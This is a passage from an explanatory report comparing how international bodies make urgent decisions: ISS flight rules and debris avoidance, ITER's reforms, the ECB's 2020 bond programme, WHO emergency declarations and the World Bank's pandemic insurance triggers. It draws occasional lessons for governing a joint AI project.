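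The secretariat could avoid that loss by adding the proposal to the next meeting's agenda on the day it sent it out, and removing it if nobody objected. Members could also agree in advance that a proposal would go to a meeting only if several governments objected. But objections tend to fall on the same proposals. A six-week extension of a maintenance contract might draw none from 25 governments, while a proposal about which country's firms should build the next data centre could draw several on the first day.

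## Decisions delegated to executives and technical bodies

A council can authorize someone else to decide, which avoids the wait for a meeting and the risk that one member will object. The director-general of the World Health Organization, for example, can declare an international health emergency without a vote by the member states. How much time this saves depends on what the council delegates and whether the person who decides also has the money and equipment to act.

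### What members hand over

Political scientists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who holds authority, and an agent, who receives some of it. Büthe (2007), reviewing a 2006 book on the subject, gives the editors' definition of delegation as a revocable "grant of authority" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. In an international organization, the principals are usually the member governments, and the agent may be a director, a committee of experts or a central bank.

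Members normally limit the delegated authority to certain subjects or sums of money. They can use reports, audits or courts to review how it is used, and they can withdraw it, though this is much harder in some organizations than in others.

The main risk is that the agent will do something the members would not have done. Suppose that a decision would take *W* weeks to get through the council and that each week of delay costs the members *c*. If the agent has a probability *p* of choosing something the council would have rejected, at an average loss of *L*, the members gain from delegating when

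*cW* > *pL*.

Members can reduce *L* by capping the sums involved or excluding irreversible actions. They can reduce *p* by choosing the agent carefully and writing clear rules. But if the agent has to consult them before each step, the delay returns. Research on international organizations suggests that members regain control of an agent more easily when the organization is not fragmented, when they monitor it centrally and when they can credibly threaten to cut its budget.

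### Flight directors on the International Space Station

The International Space Station's partners delegate decisions that can't wait even a day. According to NASA (2018), a lead flight director in Houston or Moscow is in charge of the station at all times. The director works from flight rules, which are decisions the station programme approved in advance. If no rule covers a problem, the director consults a management team when there is time, and otherwise does whatever is needed to protect the crew and the station.

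Longer-term decisions go to bodies on which each partner has a seat. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) sets out the upper levels of this chain:

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Lead flight director | Operations from minute to minute, within the flight rules |
| Mission management team, chaired by the head of NASA's station programme or a delegate | Problems that the flight rules do not cover |
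| Two panels, for operations and for research use, with one member per partner | Yearly plans and operating procedures, by consensus |
| Multilateral Coordination Board of all the partners | The combined yearly plan, and disputes that the panels cannot settle |
| Governments, through formal consultations | Political disputes on which the board cannot reach consensus |

Under the agreement, the panels should settle routine matters themselves instead of referring them to the board. The agreement also keeps political disputes out of the technical chain, so a flight director never has to rule on one.

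The partners reduce the risk of bad decisions partly through training. Flight controllers need several years to qualify, and NASA generally chooses its flight directors from the most experienced controllers. By 2017, only 91 people had qualified as NASA flight directors.

### When the station moves out of the way

The rules on orbital debris show how precise a grant of authority can be. Every eight hours, the US military compares the station's path with its catalogue of tracked objects. If an object might enter an imaginary box around the station, 50 kilometres long, 50 wide and one high, Houston calculates the probability of a collision. The flight rules then prescribe a response:

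| Level | Chance of a collision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Move, unless this would seriously disrupt operations |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Move, unless moving would put the crew at greater risk or spoil certain Russian dockings |
| Black | Above 1 in 100 | Move, unless a Russian spacecraft is in the last minutes of docking |

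The partners could have chosen a stricter threshold. But if the station moved whenever the risk exceeded 1 in a million, it might have to move every week, which would use fuel and interrupt research. In 2015, 116 objects came within the box and 111 of them ended up green. Even if each of those 111 had been just below the threshold, the chance that any of them would hit the station would have been about 1 in 900. By approving the rule, the partners accepted a risk of that size in advance.

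The estimates can change quickly. In one case that NASA describes, the risk was negligible 37 hours before the object's closest approach. It was rated yellow at 29 hours and red at 21, then briefly yellow again, and it rose above 1 in 100 with less than ten hours left. A council that needed ten days' notice for an extraordinary session could not have met in time.

Authority to move the station was of little use until engineers could prepare a manoeuvre quickly. Before 2012, they needed about 24 hours to write and test the commands. On the evening of 23 March 2012, Houston warned the crew about a fragment that would pass early the next morning. It was too late to move, so all six crew members closed the hatches and waited in their return capsules until the fragment had passed, 16.5 kilometres away. The partners have since stored ready-made manoeuvres of four sizes in the station's computers,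 so five and a half hours' warning is now enough.

When debris threatens the International Space Station, flight controllers in Houston assess the threat and those in Moscow fire the engines, so both flight directors have to approve a manoeuvre. On 30 April 2025, thrusters on a docked Russian cargo ship fired for 3 minutes and 33 seconds to move the station away from a fragment of a Chinese rocket launched in 2005. Without the manoeuvre, the fragment could have come within about 0.4 miles (640 metres) of the station, according to NASA's *Station Maneuvers to Avoid Orbital Debris* (2025).

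The International Space Station programme, rather than the flight director, makes some urgent decisions. In May 2013 the crew saw flakes of ammonia coolant drifting away from the station, and the programme decided to send astronauts outside within two days to replace a pump. Spacewalks usually take a year or more to prepare, and even the most urgent need at least nine days, according to flight director Van Cise in *Insights from NASA’s International Space Station Mission Control*. The programme hurried because engineers could find the leak more easily while it was active and because a crew member was due to leave in five days. The astronauts already knew that part of the station well, and many of the controllers had worked together on similar spacewalks the previous autumn. Van Cise warns that one success does not make it safe to do the same again.

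Each partner also keeps control of its own parts of the station, which can lead to disagreements. On 5 June 2026, two Russian cosmonauts were repairing air leaks in a Russian module, and the Russian space agency planned to cut a bracket to reach them. NASA thought this might weaken the structure. It ordered the other five people on board into a docked SpaceX capsule (陈 (2026), in *国际空间站维修新漏气点，宇航员紧急避险*). The Russian agency paused the work, and the five returned after about two hours (谭 (2026), in *国际空间站俄舱段漏气维修 宇航员短暂避险*). NASA didn't need anyone's consent to shelter the crew, but a lasting repair will take cooperation. The partners also disagree about how long to keep the station running. The United States has committed to it until 2030, while Russia has not committed beyond 2028.

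A joint AI project could write similar rules for pausing a training run, but it would need a quantity as measurable as the probability of a collision. Until developers agree on one, the project would have to rely more on the judgement of the person in charge.

### ITER's new director-general

ITER's members gave their executive more authority after the project had run into trouble. The treaty requires a management assessment every two years, and the 2013 assessment was severe. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* quotes its summary: "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control." William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the review. Its 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half.

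The problem arose partly because the director-general did not control most of the work. Each member has a domestic agency, with its own legal identity, that supplies the member's share of the components. According to the American Security Project's *The ITER Council Convened on France in June*, the agencies' representatives also held the rank of deputy director-general in the central organization, which caused confusion.

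The ITER Council received the assessment on 21 November 2013 (ITER, 2013). Motojima (2013) asked the Council for more authority and flexibility in a presentation that December. The Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation at an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014 (ITER, 2014). Installing a new director-general took another year. Bernard Bigot was nominated in November 2014, and the Council appointed him and endorsed his action plan at a one-day extraordinary meeting on 5 March 2015 (ITER, 2015).

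Bigot explained in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that he had accepted the job on condition that it carried full authority over the whole project. According to his slides for a fusion conference, he had also obtained a pledge of support from the members (Bigot (2015)). By the Council's meeting in June 2015, the project had an Executive Project Board of managers from the central team and the domestic agencies, and the project was setting up a reserve fund (ITER (2015)).

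The board meets at least once a month, in person or by video. A dispute that arises between meetings therefore waits about two weeks on average, compared with more than 13 weeks for the Council. The reserve fund helped with another cause of delay. When the central team changed a component's design, somebody had to pay the agency building it, and managers could use the fund to go ahead without first negotiating which member should bear the cost.

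There is some evidence that the work also sped up. FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* reports that by June 2016 the project had reached every milestone due since the previous November on time or early. But that record covers only seven months, and meeting construction milestones does not prove that managers were deciding faster.

The members kept the largest decisions for themselves. In November 2015 Bigot presented a new schedule to replace one he had called "totally unrealistic". *ITER Council Puts Off Approval of New ITER Schedule* (2015) reports that the Council ordered an independent review instead of approving it. ITER (2015) said it would release the details only in June 2016, once all the parties had agreed. The Council then approved a schedule that ITER abandoned in 2024 after further delays.

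A stronger executive could do little about the causes of those delays. Bigot's authority could help settle who should repair a defective part of the reactor, but the repair took as long as the engineering required. He also could not make governments pay, as the American funding cut for fiscal 2017 showed.

The reform was also slow, with almost 19 months passing between the Council's receipt of the assessment and the June 2015 meeting. A joint AI project that waited for a crisis before giving its director more power could release or miss several models in that time, so its founders would do better to set the director's powers in the original agreement.

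### The European Central Bank in March 2020

The European Central Bank (ECB) manages the euro, and its main task is to keep prices stable. Its Governing Council consists of a six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks, which numbered 19 in 2020.

At a scheduled meeting on 12 March 2020, the Council approved €120 billion of additional bond purchases. Conditions worsened within days as governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19. By 18 March the main index of euro-area shares had fallen nearly 40 per cent in four weeks. Some governments' borrowing costs had risen much more than others', which threatened the ECB's ability to conduct a single policy for all of them.

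The Council held an unscheduled meeting that Wednesday night (Randow, 2020, *ECB announces 750 billion euro pandemic bond-buying program*). According to the ECB's *Meeting of 18 March 2020* (2020), chief economist Philip Lane proposed buying €750 billion of government and private securities by the end of the year. All the members agreed that the bank had to act forcefully, and a large majority supported the new programme, though some would have preferred to expand an existing one. The Council approved the proposal on the same call, and purchases began on 26 March.

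The Council could do this in an evening because EU governments had settled the hardest questions long before. The EU treaties make price stability the ECB's main objective, allow it to trade in financial markets, and forbid governments to give Council members instructions. The Council normally decides by simple majority, so the members who preferred a different programme could not block this one. Under a rotation system, 21 of the 25 members could vote that month.

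The ECB also didn't need anyone to appropriate money, because a central bank creates the money it uses to buy bonds. It already had a purchase programme to copy. The new one covered the same types of asset and again used the capital key, each national central bank's share in the ECB's capital, as the starting point for dividing government bond purchases between countries. The Council delegated part of its authority further by letting the Executive Board depart from that division temporarily when market conditions required it.

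The EU's recovery fund, which was about as large, took a year from proposal to final ratification. The comparison somewhat overstates the ECB's advantage in speed, because the bank was buying securities it could hold or sell, while the governments were deciding who would receive grants and who would repay the debt. Still, some of the ECB's purchases affected how much governments paid to borrow, and no government or parliament had voted on them.

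### Who checks an independent bank

The amount approved on 18 March equalled about 60 per cent of the EU's regular seven-year budget. Critics of such programmes argue that unelected officials should not make decisions with such large effects on savers, house prices and public debt. Defenders usually reply that elected governments chose to make the bank independent because they expected to be tempted to create money for short-term needs.

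Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took up the first argument on 5 May 2020, in a case about a government-bond programme the ECB began in 2015. By seven votes to one, the judges found that the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its monetary aims. The EU's own Court of Justice had upheld the programme in 2018, but the German court called that judgment incomprehensible and refused to follow it. Unless the ECB showed within three months that the purchases were proportionate, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

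The Bundesbank never had to withdraw from the purchases. The ECB supplied documents on its reasoning, and in July the German parliament declared itself satisfied. The judges had also said that their ruling did not cover the pandemic programme. The review therefore made the ECB explain its decision but did not reverse it, and it came five years after the purchases began. That was far too late for a review meant to prevent harm, though an earlier one might have slowed the ECB down.

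On 18 March, some members of the Governing Council had worried about how far their authority extended. Lane proposed announcing that the ECB would, if necessary, reconsider its self-imposed limits on how much of a country's debt it could buy. Several members had reservations, because the limits helped to show that the bank was not financing governments, which the treaty forbids. They accepted a carefully worded statement. Seven weeks later, the German court relied partly on these limits when it found that the older programme had not broken that ban.

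This is a case of the drift that worries principals, although the members of the Council disagreed about how serious it was. An agent that relaxes its own limits in an emergency may be doing what its principals would want, but they find out only afterwards. Three weeks later, the ECB published an account that reported the objections without naming who made them. This anonymity lets central bankers speak freely but makes it harder for the public to hold any of them responsible.

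EU governments could not easily have taken the power back, because every member state must ratify a change to the ECB's treaty mandate. The ITER Council, by contrast, could replace its director-general, and the station's partners can rewrite a flight rule. The ECB's stronger protection makes it more dependable in a crisis, but also makes a mistake in its original mandate very hard to correct.

### When delegated authority held

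The station's partners and the ECB's founders each delegated a task whose purpose they already agreed on. No partner wants debris to hit the station, and the euro countries had accepted by treaty the goal of stable prices. ITER's members all wanted a reactor but disagreed about how much to pay for it and how soon, and the Council kept control of those questions.

Agreement on the purpose can weaken when the stakes rise. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues point out in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* that states let people die in Bosnia, Rwanda and Congo rather than give peacekeepers the authority and capacity to act. Members of a joint AI project might let its director choose training methods for years, then insist on deciding themselves once a model became useful to their armed forces. A treaty as strong as the ECB's could prevent that, but governments are unlikely to give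 up control of such a model so completely. MacAskill's proposal would instead give the leaders of all the founding members kill switches.

Members may find it easier to delegate the power to stop than the power to proceed. A director who pauses a training run by mistake delays the project by days or weeks, and the council can order a restart. Releasing a model's weights to the public is irreversible, so the loss from a wrong decision, *L*, could be enormous, and even a small chance of error could outweigh months of delay. Pauses also have drawbacks, as OpenAI found in 2026, and a director who feared blame might pause too often.

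Authority also held up better when the agent already had the means to use it. The ECB could create money, and the station had fuel and ready-made commands on board. Bigot had a reserve fund for design changes but depended on governments for anything larger. The director in the earlier example waited fifteen months to order extra chips. With authority to expand the cluster by up to half and enough money in reserve, the director could have ordered them at once. The project itself would have to hold the reserve, because Congress could take back uncommitted money from an American agency.

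## How quickly the World Health Organization declares emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009. Its Director-General decides after hearing from experts. The time from first report to declaration has ranged from a week to almost a year.

### The procedure

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. The 2005 version took effect in 2007, and amendments to it took effect in September 2025. *Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions a government asks to assess an unusual health event: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to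 at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. WHO can also ask a government to confirm press reports and other unofficial information.

The Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and an Emergency Committee of outside experts that WHO assembles for the event. The committee's advice is not binding.

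The regulations let the Director-General declare an emergency without the committee's advice if the affected government agrees that there is one. The committee then only has to advise on what countries should do about it. If the Director-General and the government can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must also ask the committee about the declaration. In May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda two days before the committee met. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026) reports that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before hearing from the committee.

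### What a declaration compels

A declaration requires very little of governments. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* lists the main practical results of a declaration as information for all countries, a meeting of the committee, and temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel. Governments can ignore the recommendations. A government whose own measures significantly disrupt international travel must explain them to WHO, but the regulations set no penalty. They also don't oblige anyone to pay for the response.

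In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO told unaffected countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. Within three days the United States, which had left WHO, was barring citizens of Congo and Uganda from entry. WHO's Director-General mostly has to persuade, whereas an International Space Station flight director can order a manoeuvre and see it carried out.

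### The nine declarations

| Emergency | First report to WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from report | Days from first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | 0 |
| Polio | No single report | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 2 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika virus | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | 0 |
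| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 273 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 8 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 30 |
| Mpox, new variant | No single report | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | – | 0 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | −2 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The table measures the Zika delay from Brazil's report of birth defects, which gives 94 days. Measuring from May 2015, when Brazil confirmed the virus itself, would give about 270 days. Polio and the new variant of mpox had been spreading for a long time, so neither has an obvious starting date. WHO's outbreak reports date the 2026 decision to 16 May, a day earlier than its formal statement.

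For the seven emergencies with a starting date, the median delay before declaration was 77 days. Most of the delay usually came before the committee first met. Excluding the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak, the delays for the other six totaled 358 days, 318 of them before the first meetings. Unlike the ITER Council, the committee has no fixed meeting schedule. In 2009 it met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, so the long waits were mostly for the Director-General to call a meeting.

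The table also leaves out events that the WHO never declared emergencies. A committee on MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending a declaration.

### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The United States reported two cases of a new influenza virus in California on 18 April 2009, while Mexico was investigating an outbreak of severe pneumonia. A week later, Director-General Margaret Chan convened the committee and declared an emergency the same day. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, the committee proposed that countries watch more closely for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness.

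The virus proved milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, argues that this experience hastened WHO's retreat from running outbreak responses to issuing guidelines. It links that retreat to WHO's hesitation over Ebola.

WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, when there were 49 known cases and 29 deaths. The virus was already reaching Liberia, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene the emergency committee until 6 August, when there were more than 1,700 cases in four countries. The committee advised her to declare an international emergency, and she did so on 8 August.

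The Liberia paper argues that the outbreak met the legal criteria in March and that the delay caused unnecessary illness and death. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. In March, however, officials could still regard the outbreak as local, because health workers had contained every earlier Ebola outbreak without an international emergency declaration. By late June the disease was spreading in three countries and that view was much harder to defend, but Chan waited another six weeks to declare one.

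### COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022

Doctors in Wuhan, China, identified the first case of COVID-19 on 8 December 2019, and the outbreak became public on 31 December, according to *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Maffioli, 2020). In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), one of the committee's 15 members describes its work. The committee met on 22 January and was split almost evenly. Tedros asked it to continue the next day, but the members still disagreed. Some thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were only a few cases abroad. The committee asked the Chinese authorities for more data instead of advising a declaration (Villarreal, 2022).

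When the committee met again on 30 January, nearly all members supported a declaration, and Tedros made one that day. The committee had better evidence than it had a week earlier, but much of it showed that the virus had spread. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week, partly because of more testing, and people had caught the virus from one another in several other countries.

In June 2022 most of the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. At its second meeting, on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Opponents pointed out that few patients had died and worried that a declaration would stigmatize men who have sex with men, who accounted for most of the cases. Despite the opposition, Tedros declared an emergency two days later, when WHO had reports of more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories.

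This was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's support. If a declaration had required a committee majority, the nine opponents could have blocked it. The Director-General decided quickly after the committee met, but the declaration still came 11 weeks after the first report.

### Why declarations come late

Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the sources of delay in the H1N1, Ebola and Zika emergencies. They found that slow political mobilization caused more delay than poor surveillance, according to a summary by York University. The three cases did not support their expectation that responses would be faster for outbreaks that were more severe or threatened more people. Responses were quicker when the disease was new or had infected Americans. These patterns are hypotheses, since they are based on only three cases.

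In West Africa, Ebola spread unnoticed for about three months, and WHO then took four and a half months to declare an emergency. In the 2026 outbreak in Congo, most of the delay came before the first alert. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reported that WHO believed the outbreak had probably begun about two months before 20 May. Tedros declared an emergency 12 days after the first alert and two days after a laboratory had identified the virus.

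The obstacles in 2026 were practical, and a quicker Director-General or a bolder committee could not have removed them. The outbreak began in Ituri, a province at war, and the early symptoms resembled malaria and typhoid. Local laboratories tested the first 20 samples with a kit that detects the most common Ebola virus but misses the rarer Bundibugyo virus, and all came back negative. Only one laboratory in the country could identify Bundibugyo, and it was 1,700 kilometres away in Kinshasa.

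Researchers have measured detection more systematically than declarations. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* uses WHO reports on 347 outbreaks to compare how soon people discovered and announced them before and after the regulations took effect in June 2007. An earlier study of the 281 outbreaks up to 2009 found a median of 23 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report, with the time to discovery falling by 7.3 per cent a year. These figures omit outbreaks that never reached WHO's reports, so the true delays were probably longer.

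Fear of harming trade and travel explains some of the slower decisions. In June 2014, WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected African countries and hurt their economies, according to emails the Associated Press published in 2015. In June 2019, the acting chair of the committee on Ebola in eastern Congo said that a declaration would bring no benefit and could do a great deal of damage. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread, but for the third time advised against a declaration. It changed its advice a month later, after a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

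A simple model shows how much this fear can matter. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak will spread widely. Suppose that an early declaration brings a net benefit *B* if it does, and does harm *H* if it does not. The Director-General should declare an emergency when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a needless declaration does a quarter as much harm as a useful one does good, declaring an emergency is worthwhile once the probability that it is needed exceeds 20 per cent. If governments respond with travel bans that double the harm, that threshold rises to 33 per cent, and the Director-General has to wait for more evidence. Governments that ignore WHO's advice on travel therefore slow later declarations.

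The regulations also gave the Director-General only two options, to declare an emergency or not. After COVID-19, both Tedros and the committee criticized this as too restrictive, according to *To tier or not to tier*. A panel reviewing the Ebola response had proposed an intermediate alert in 2015, and others later suggested a traffic-light system. If a lower level had been available, the committee that split in January 2020 might have agreed on a warning immediately. But governments might also have treated the warning as permission to wait, or imposed travel bans anyway. The idea was eventually dropped.

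Vague criteria make disagreements harder to settle. In a 2020 study that Villarreal cites, Mullen and colleagues examined 66 committee statements and found that committees had applied the three legal criteria inconsistently and often failed to explain which ones an event had met. The regulations have no numerical thresholds like those in the space station's debris rules.

### The rules since September 2025

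WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024 (Phelan and Gostin, 2025, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*). The amendments made equity and solidarity principles of the regulations and added a new level, the "pandemic emergency". This is a public health emergency of international concern that involves a communicable disease. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

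The new "pandemic emergency" level sits above the existing international emergency, so it can't provide an earlier warning. It lets the Director-General distinguish a disease like COVID-19 from a severe regional outbreak. In May 2026, Tedros declared Ebola in Congo and Uganda an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The committee agreed with both judgements on 19 May, and the temporary recommendations followed three days later, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

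The amendments took effect through a kind of silence procedure, in which governments that did not want them had to reject them by 19 July 2025. They became binding on most of the others on 19 September, more than 15 months after adoption. The United States, Italy and Israel were among the governments that rejected them, and the earlier version of the regulations continued to apply to these countries. Their rejections did not delay the new rules for other countries, as they could have if the amendments had required unanimous ratification.

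### When money and national action followed

Money and national measures have followed declarations at very different speeds:

| Declaration | What followed | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 25 April 2009 | The US president asked Congress for $1.5 billion | 3 |
| Ebola, 8 August 2014 | The United States announced a large military deployment to West Africa | 39 |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | WHO published a response plan | 4 |
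| | Italy ordered a national lockdown | 39 |
| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | The United States declared its own emergency | 12 |
| Ebola, 17 May 2026 | The UN allocated up to $60 million | 5 |
| | WHO announced a $518 million joint plan | 19 |

These intervals don't show that the declarations caused the actions. In 2014, for example, two American aid workers fell ill in Liberia shortly before the declaration, and cases rose steeply in the weeks after it. Either could have prompted the American deployment.

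Some help does not depend on WHO declaring an international emergency. After Ebola struck West Africa, WHO's members created a Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, with a target of $100 million, so that the agency could release money within 24 hours without waiting for donors. The fund does not require a declaration. The World Bank's pandemic insurance did not require one either, though it had its own conditions for paying out. WHO (2026) reported that it delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours of Congo declaring the outbreak on 15 May 2026.

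A fund of this size can pay for the first teams and supplies but not for a long response. WHO had released $3.9 million in emergency funding by the time Congo had 101 confirmed cases, according to ACIPC, an Australasian association for infection control. On 4 June officials estimated that the response would cost about $115 million, of which they had secured 35 per cent, or about $40 million (Mark (2026), in *Ebola Virus*). The next day WHO and its partners announced a six-month, $518 million plan that also covered preparations in other countries (CP24, *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak*, 2026). The money already secured was 8 per cent of the new total.

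*UN allocates $60 million emergency fund to tackle Ebola outbreak* (Nairametrics, 2026) reported that the UN's $60 million came from an existing emergency fund. That is why it could follow in five days, while most of the other funding depended on new promises from donors.

### Whether earlier declarations would have helped

The 2026 outbreak is strong evidence that a fast declaration is not enough to contain an outbreak. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The 2018–20 outbreak in the same region caused about 3,500 cases, although WHO took 350 days to declare an emergency. Health workers had an effective vaccine in 2018 but none in 2026, which probably mattered far more than the date of the declaration.

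Uganda and Congo received the same declaration on the same day, and by the committee's next meeting, in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). Health workers in Uganda had listed 127 contacts of the first two patients by 18 May. In Congo, health workers were following up only 21 per cent of contacts on 21 May because of fighting and restrictions on movement (WHO 2026). Uganda also had far fewer cases to begin with, so security and health services explain only part of the difference.

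If Tedros had declared COVID-19 an emergency on 23 January 2020 instead of 30 January, governments would have had one more week of warning, but most made little use of the five weeks after the declaration. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had asked for, later called February 2020 a lost month.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the strongest case for an earlier declaration. The delay lasted months, the affected countries could not manage alone, and isolation and safe burials could slow the disease without a vaccine. A declaration in April or even June might have brought foreign treatment centres while there were hundreds of patients instead of thousands. But donors might not have responded to a small outbreak in poor countries as they did to a large one that had reached their own citizens. Maffioli argues that COVID-19 drew a faster response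 than Ebola because of China's importance to the world economy.

Helen Clark, co-chair of the Independent Panel, considers any declaration a sign that governments have already acted too late. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that she would put the money into local health care and detection before outbreaks spread. The panel's example is mpox. After the 2022 declaration, wealthy countries vaccinated their own people, but the vaccines did not reach Congo, where the disease had circulated for decades. A new variant emerged there in 2023, and WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024, a day after Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared its own.

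## Decisions agreed in advance

Governments can agree in advance on what will happen if a certain condition arises, so that later someone only has to establish that the condition has been met. The results have varied widely. The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 1,800 people. In contrast, a rule written in 2015 restored UN sanctions on Iran in 30 days over the objections of China and Russia.

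### The parts of a trigger

A pre-agreed trigger has five parts: an indicator to watch, a threshold, someone to certify that the indicator has crossed it, an action, and a way to stop the action. In the space station's debris rules, for example, the indicator is the probability of a collision, Houston certifies it, and the action is a manoeuvre.

Triggers differ in what members still have to do after certification. With an automatic trigger, the action follows without any further decision. A trigger that reverses the default sets a deadline, and the action follows unless members agree to block it before then. An advance authorization provides permission or money, as advance appropriations do in the United States, but somebody still has to decide to use it. If members are deadlocked, an automatic trigger or a reversed default still produces action, while an advance authorization may go unused.

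### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

Donors were slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, so the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility two years later. In July 2017 the facility bought up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Most of the cover came from bonds, whose buyers would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

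| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cases | At least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible for World Bank lending |
| Duration | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | More than 20 per cent of cases confirmed |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in countries eligible for World Bank lending |

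AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, checked the conditions against WHO data. No government had to vote on whether to pay.

The rules for Ebola also required 20 deaths in each of two countries. By December 2018, deaths in eastern Congo had passed the level for a payout of $28.5 million, 30 per cent of the $95 million in bonds that covered the disease, but the outbreak had not met the condition on spread, according to Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*. By August 2019 it had killed more than 1,800 people in Congo and two in neighbouring Uganda, and the insurance had still paid nothing, Business Insurance's *Pandemic bonds fail to pay out for Ebola outbreak* (2019) reports. In effect, Congo did not receive the money because health workers had kept the disease from spreading in Uganda.

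Congo did get money from a separate fund that the facility's donors could spend at their discretion. The fund provided $50 million for this outbreak in 2019 and $11.4 million for a smaller one in 2018, and the money went out within days of the donors' approval.

COVID-19 met all the conditions, but slowly. If the 12 weeks ran from 31 December 2019, when the outbreak became public, the insurance could not have paid before 24 March 2020. Cases first grew fast enough in the week beginning 31 March, and AIR needed the following week's data to confirm this. Its report was dated 16 April, 107 days after the outbreak became public, whereas WHO had declared an emergency after 30 days. On 27 April the donors divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

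The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 known cases when the conditions were met, 0.62 per cent of the world total, so for them the money was not as late as the 107 days suggest. The payout was 1.8 times the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan calls the ambition to plan for such a risk prescient. But the insurance expired in July 2020 and the Bank did not renew it, so it would have paid nothing if the pandemic had started six months later.

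The strict conditions kept the insurance affordable, because investors charge more for a bond they are more likely to lose money on. They also made a payout unlikely. According to *Consider inequality*, a paper on the effects of the coronavirus epidemic, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified. In *Pandemic bonds*, Jonas (2019) argues that the scheme drained potential resources from Congo. The premiums would have covered all the facility's cash payments for Ebola, with $45.8 million left over, but that surplus is less than a quarter of what the insurance paid for COVID-19.

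### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

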